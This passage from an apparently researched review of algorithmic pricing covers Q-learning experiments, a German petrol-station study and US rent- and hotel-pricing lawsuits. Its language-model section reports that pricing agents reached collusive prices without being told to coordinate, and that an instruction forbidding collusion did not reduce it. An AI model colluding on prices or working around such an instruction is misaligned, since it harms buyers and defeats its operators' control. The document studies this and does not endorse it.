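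Dorner complained that simulation studies rarely explain why people could not collude just as well in the same simple market. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) tested this with 313 participants. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less. The competitive benchmark was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. Participants played three games, of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. The pricing programs had learned beforehand by playing against each other, and they stopped learning before the experiment began.

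| Sellers in the market | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

Two programs colluded almost perfectly and clearly did better than two people. With three sellers, the programs' advantage disappeared as people gained experience. The average price among three people rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third. A price of 2.40 is far enough above 1 to suggest that Kühn went too far in calling silent collusion among three people "very rare", at least for a market this simple.

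One program selling alongside two people seems to have made the market more competitive, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.07). The program's strategy probably explains this. It charged 4 if all three sellers had charged 4 or all three had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. Two people who did not know this rule would rarely both charge 1 at once, so the program kept charging 1. The lowest price sets the market price.

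The comparison favours the programs, because Werner chose learning settings that produced profitable strategies which were hard to exploit. Across all the settings tried, 53% of programs in three-firm markets learned to charge the competitive price. The chosen settings also required far more practice than the people had. The people reached 2.40 within 53 rounds, while the programs' exploration formula had them picking random prices more than 1% of the time until about round 460 million in two-firm markets and about round 7.5 million in three-firm markets.

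It is also unclear how many firms use this kind of software. Werner cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning, and a survey in which 27% of pricing tools for online sellers were advertised as self-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

### Language models

Language models such as those behind chatbots largely avoid the problem of learning time, because a firm can give one a written instruction and recent sales figures and ask it for a price. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) ran the first prominent experiment of this kind. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), their models quickly reached supracompetitive prices without communicating or being told anything about coordination. Small, seemingly innocent changes in the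 instructions affected how high prices went. The models' written plans also included concerns about starting price wars.

A model that writes about avoiding a price war is closer to Ezrachi and Stucke's Digital Eye than anything in the Q-learning experiments. It also complicates Harrington's argument that software has no understanding for a court to find, because the model at least appears to understand why it should not undercut. But such explanations are uncertain evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

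These first results did not show whether collusion would survive between firms that set up their software differently. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested differences in patience. When the instructions told both models to value future profits (δ = 0.95), they settled at an average price of $1.80. When one model was told to consider only current profit (δ = 0), the average fell to $1.62 across 10 runs. Prices took about 141 rounds on average to meet the study's test for having settled, compared with hundreds of thousands for Q-learning. In one typical run, the patient model charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60, so the patient model lowered its price considerably without getting its rival to cooperate fully.

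*Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that mixing different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. This weakens the objection that simulated collusion depends on identical software, at least for language models. The same paper describes an experiment in which forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but an enforcement mechanism did. A firm that tells its model to obey competition law may therefore still end up with collusive prices.

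## Evidence from real markets and courts, 2020 to 2026

Evidence from real markets is much scarcer than evidence from simulations, largely because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. The most detailed study covers German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that stations earned higher margins after adopting pricing software, but only if they had competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

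### Which stations used software?

Ezrachi and Stucke had already used petrol stations as an example, citing a2i Systems, a Danish company whose pricing software had reportedly raised margins by 5%. That figure is weak evidence of collusion, because software could also raise margins by predicting demand better. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to compare stations that face competition with stations that don't.

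German petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit within a minute. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They subtracted taxes and the regional wholesale price from each pump price to get the station's margin.

The reports do not reveal who uses software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing behaviour:

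1. They tracked three things at each station: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how long it took to respond to a rival's change.
2. For each of these, they ran a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
3. If at least two of the sharpest changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

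This method identified 3,323 adopters. Over half of them changed their behaviour in the spring or summer of 2017, and a German trade magazine reported that a2i's software had become available that summer. Among stations where the number of price changes shifted, the average rose from 6 a day to 9. Where response times shifted, they fell from 64 minutes to 54, still far slower than the milliseconds that Ezrachi and Stucke wrote about.

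The published version uses four measures. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), write in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the team replaced the size of price changes with how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. Under these measures, about 20% of stations count as adopters.

### The parent brand as an instrument

Comparing margins before and after adoption could be misleading. For example, a station might buy software because local competition is getting tougher. That competition would also reduce its margins, which would hide any gain from the software.

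Economists deal with this by finding an "instrument", something that makes adoption more likely but affects margins in no other way. Assad and colleagues used decisions by the station's parent brand, such as Aral or Shell. A brand can encourage adoption by training staff and subsidising equipment, and its national decisions should not depend on conditions at one station. Brands did not announce these decisions, so the researchers used the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted as a proxy. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to adopt. They then estimated how margins changed with the part of adoption predicted by that share.

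The result depends heavily on the instrument, because without it the estimated effect of adoption on margins was negligible. The instrument would fail if brands introduced software together with some other change in pricing policy. Shell, for instance, had introduced a price-matching guarantee in 2015, which other economists found had raised prices. The main findings did not change when the researchers left out either Shell's or Aral's stations, and the effect disappeared when they used an unrelated brand as the instrument. These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out a new pricing policy that several brands introduced alongside the software.

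### What happened to margins

The 2021 version has the most detailed results. A market here is a postcode.

| Who adopted | Change in average margin, euro cents per litre | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no competitor | +0.3 | ±1.0 |
| A station with competitors | +0.9 | ±0.4 |
| One of two stations | −0.8 | ±1.6 |
| Both of two stations | +3.2 | ±2.4 |

In two-station markets without software, the average margin was about 8.4 cents, so an increase of 3.2 cents amounts to 38%. Drivers would notice it less, because the pump price rose by about 4 cents from €1.35, or 3%, which adds €2 to a 50-litre tank.

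The estimates changed between versions of the paper. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported that margins rose 9% for adopters with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The version a journal later accepted reported an average rise of about 15% for all adopters and almost 40% where every station in a two- or three-station market adopted. In both versions, margins rose more where every station adopted, but the margin of error in the table for two-station markets runs from 10% to about 66%.

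### Signs of softer competition

If software raised margins only by predicting demand or tracking wholesale prices better, it should help stations without competitors as much as any others. The first two rows of the table are weak evidence against this explanation, because the estimate for stations without competitors is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.9 cents. Markets with two stations provide better evidence, because margins there rose only when both stations bought the software. If the software only improved prediction or tracking, a station should have gained from it whether or not its competitor bought it too.

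The increase also took time. Margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted and 1.2 cents higher in the next six. Neither increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. After a year, margins were 3.9 cents higher. Critics of the Q-learning experiments suspected that the programs had merely failed to learn to compete. If that had happened here, margins should have been high at the start and perhaps fallen as the programs improved.

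The change in pricing behaviour fits Ezrachi and Stucke's argument about speed. After both stations adopted software, the probability that one responded to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. They did not respond any faster to price rises. In markets without software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about 10% of days, but it almost never did so where both had adopted it.

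The three-station result in the published version also bears on Kühn's claim that three sellers rarely collude without communicating. But German petrol stations had watched each other's prices for years, and they meet nearly every condition on Ezrachi and Stucke's list. The study therefore tests their theory in a market where it is most likely to hold, and does not estimate the effect in other industries.

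### What remains uncertain

The finding for two-station markets rests on few cases, because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the researchers could not follow many of these markets for much more than a year after both stations had adopted.

Assad and colleagues also never saw the software, so a change in a station's pricing could have come from a new manager, although this would not explain why so many stations changed in the same few months. The supplier is also in dispute. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

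It is unclear whether a2i's software could learn to collude. According to the company's published outline, the program collects prices, sales and traffic data, uses a neural network to predict the outcome of different prices, and sets the price that best meets the owner's goal. The outline does not mention the random price experiments that Q-learning relies on. Other suppliers disclose even less about their methods.

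Assad and colleagues compare the year-long delay with the slow learning in the Bologna simulations, but the comparison is weak. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, whereas the Bologna programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The timescales match only if every few minutes without a price change also count as a round.

A simpler explanation is that the software may have followed a fixed rule to match every price cut, which would produce the same quick responses as a program that had learned to punish. That would make this an example of Predictable Agent. Neighbouring stations may also have bought from the same supplier, whose software could then have coordinated their prices, and that could make it Hub and Spoke. It would be Digital Eye, the scenario in dispute, only if separate programs had learned to collude by themselves. Clark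 and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show which stations share a supplier.

### High prices without collusion

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. Their data included hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines at five large retailers. In their model, simple pricing rules like these raise prices even when nobody colludes.

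For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 3.33, the competitive benchmark, and earns 22.2. If seller B instead installs software that instantly sets the most profitable response to seller A's price, B's price becomes (10 + A's price) ÷ 4. A knows that B will partly match any price cut, so cutting wins A fewer customers than before. A's best price rises to 3.57, and B's software responds with 3.39. A then earns 22.3 and B earns 23.0.

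Both prices are above the competitive level, and both sellers are better off. But B's software only sets the price that is best for B at each moment, and does not punish A. This suggests that Ezrachi and Stucke's description of Predictable Agent was too narrow, because one firm's fast software can raise prices even if its rival has none. The example is also a problem for Harrington's proposed ban, since B's rule neither rewards high prices nor punishes cuts.

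This model does not seem to explain the German results. It predicts the largest price increases where one firm has much better technology than the other, but Assad and colleagues found no change where only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

Pricing software is common. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that software priced more than a third of Amazon's best-selling items in 2014 and 2015. It also cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry, which found that most retailers tracked competitors' online prices and that two-thirds of those retailers used software to adjust their own prices. Evidence that such software has softened competition exists for far fewer markets.

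The petrol and Bologna teams both contributed to that 2021 paper, which credits Ezrachi, Stucke and Mehra with the early warnings and cites Schwalbe among the economists who thought autonomous collusion unlikely in practice. It concludes that pricing algorithms "may increase the likelihood of collusion in some markets", as legal scholars had suggested and many economists had doubted. This supports the cautious version of Ezrachi and Stucke's claim, but both teams were judging the importance of their own results.

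### The cases Schrepel could not find

Schrepel found no cases on "algorithmic collusion" when he searched court records in 2020. But in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters alleged that RealPage had enabled about 50 large apartment owners and managers to collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Tennessee approved the renters' settlements in October 2026.

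The US Department of Justice settled with RealPage in November 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *2025 Antitrust Round Up*, the settlement bars RealPage from marketing algorithms that use competitively sensitive information less than a year old or related to active leases. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but did not admit liability. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and injunctions, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District's own case.

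These settlements leave open whether the landlords had an illegal agreement. Two appeals courts have considered a similar question about casino hotels that used Cendyn's software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for hotels in Las Vegas. It held that competitors do not break antitrust law merely by licensing the same program, as Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* explains. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against hotels in Atlantic City.

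The Atlantic City case depended partly on how the judges read the complaint. The lower court thought the guests had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The Third Circuit thought they had, because the complaint said the software processed each hotel's private data "along with" similar data from competitors, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Third Circuit decided only that the guests had plausibly alleged an agreement, which they still have to prove. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues think the dispute could reach the Supreme Court (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026).

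In a California case, renters alleged that Yardi, another supplier of rental software, had helped landlords fix prices. In October 2025 the judge ruled for Yardi without a trial, relying heavily on evidence about its source code, according to LexBlog. The renters had not shown that Yardi used one client's confidential data to advise another. This supports Sethi's point that experts can inspect a program in a way they cannot inspect a manager's mind. However, Kühn's worry was about deciding whether a pricing rule is collusive, which is much harder than tracing where data goes.

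These cases support Ezrachi and Stucke more than Schrepel on one point. Their Hub and Spoke scenario has led to major litigation, and courts are debating the legal question they identified. But Schrepel's "old wine" also describes the cases well, since the courts are applying the ordinary law of conspiracy.

Some legislators have decided that ordinary antitrust law is not enough. In October 2025 California made it illegal to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, as Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025) reports. New York went further and banned algorithmic pricing in the rental market. In January 2026 RealPage was asking a court to block the New York law, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Local governments have also passed restrictions, and landlords now face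 lawsuits under them. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) suggests that these rules may offer plaintiffs a simpler route than antitrust law.

All these cases concern software that competitors share, while the poster cases of 2015 and 2016 concerned agreements between people. As of December 2026, no court or competition authority appears to have found autonomous algorithmic collusion. Because such collusion is generally legal, the lack of findings is little evidence of how common it is. Clark and Ershov say that most countries' competition laws would not forbid the conduct they suspect in Germany if stations adopted the software independently.

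In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered changing the law but wanted more evidence first. It suggested that, if such evidence emerged, firms that had broken competition law should have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and that liability might also extend to the suppliers who design the algorithms.
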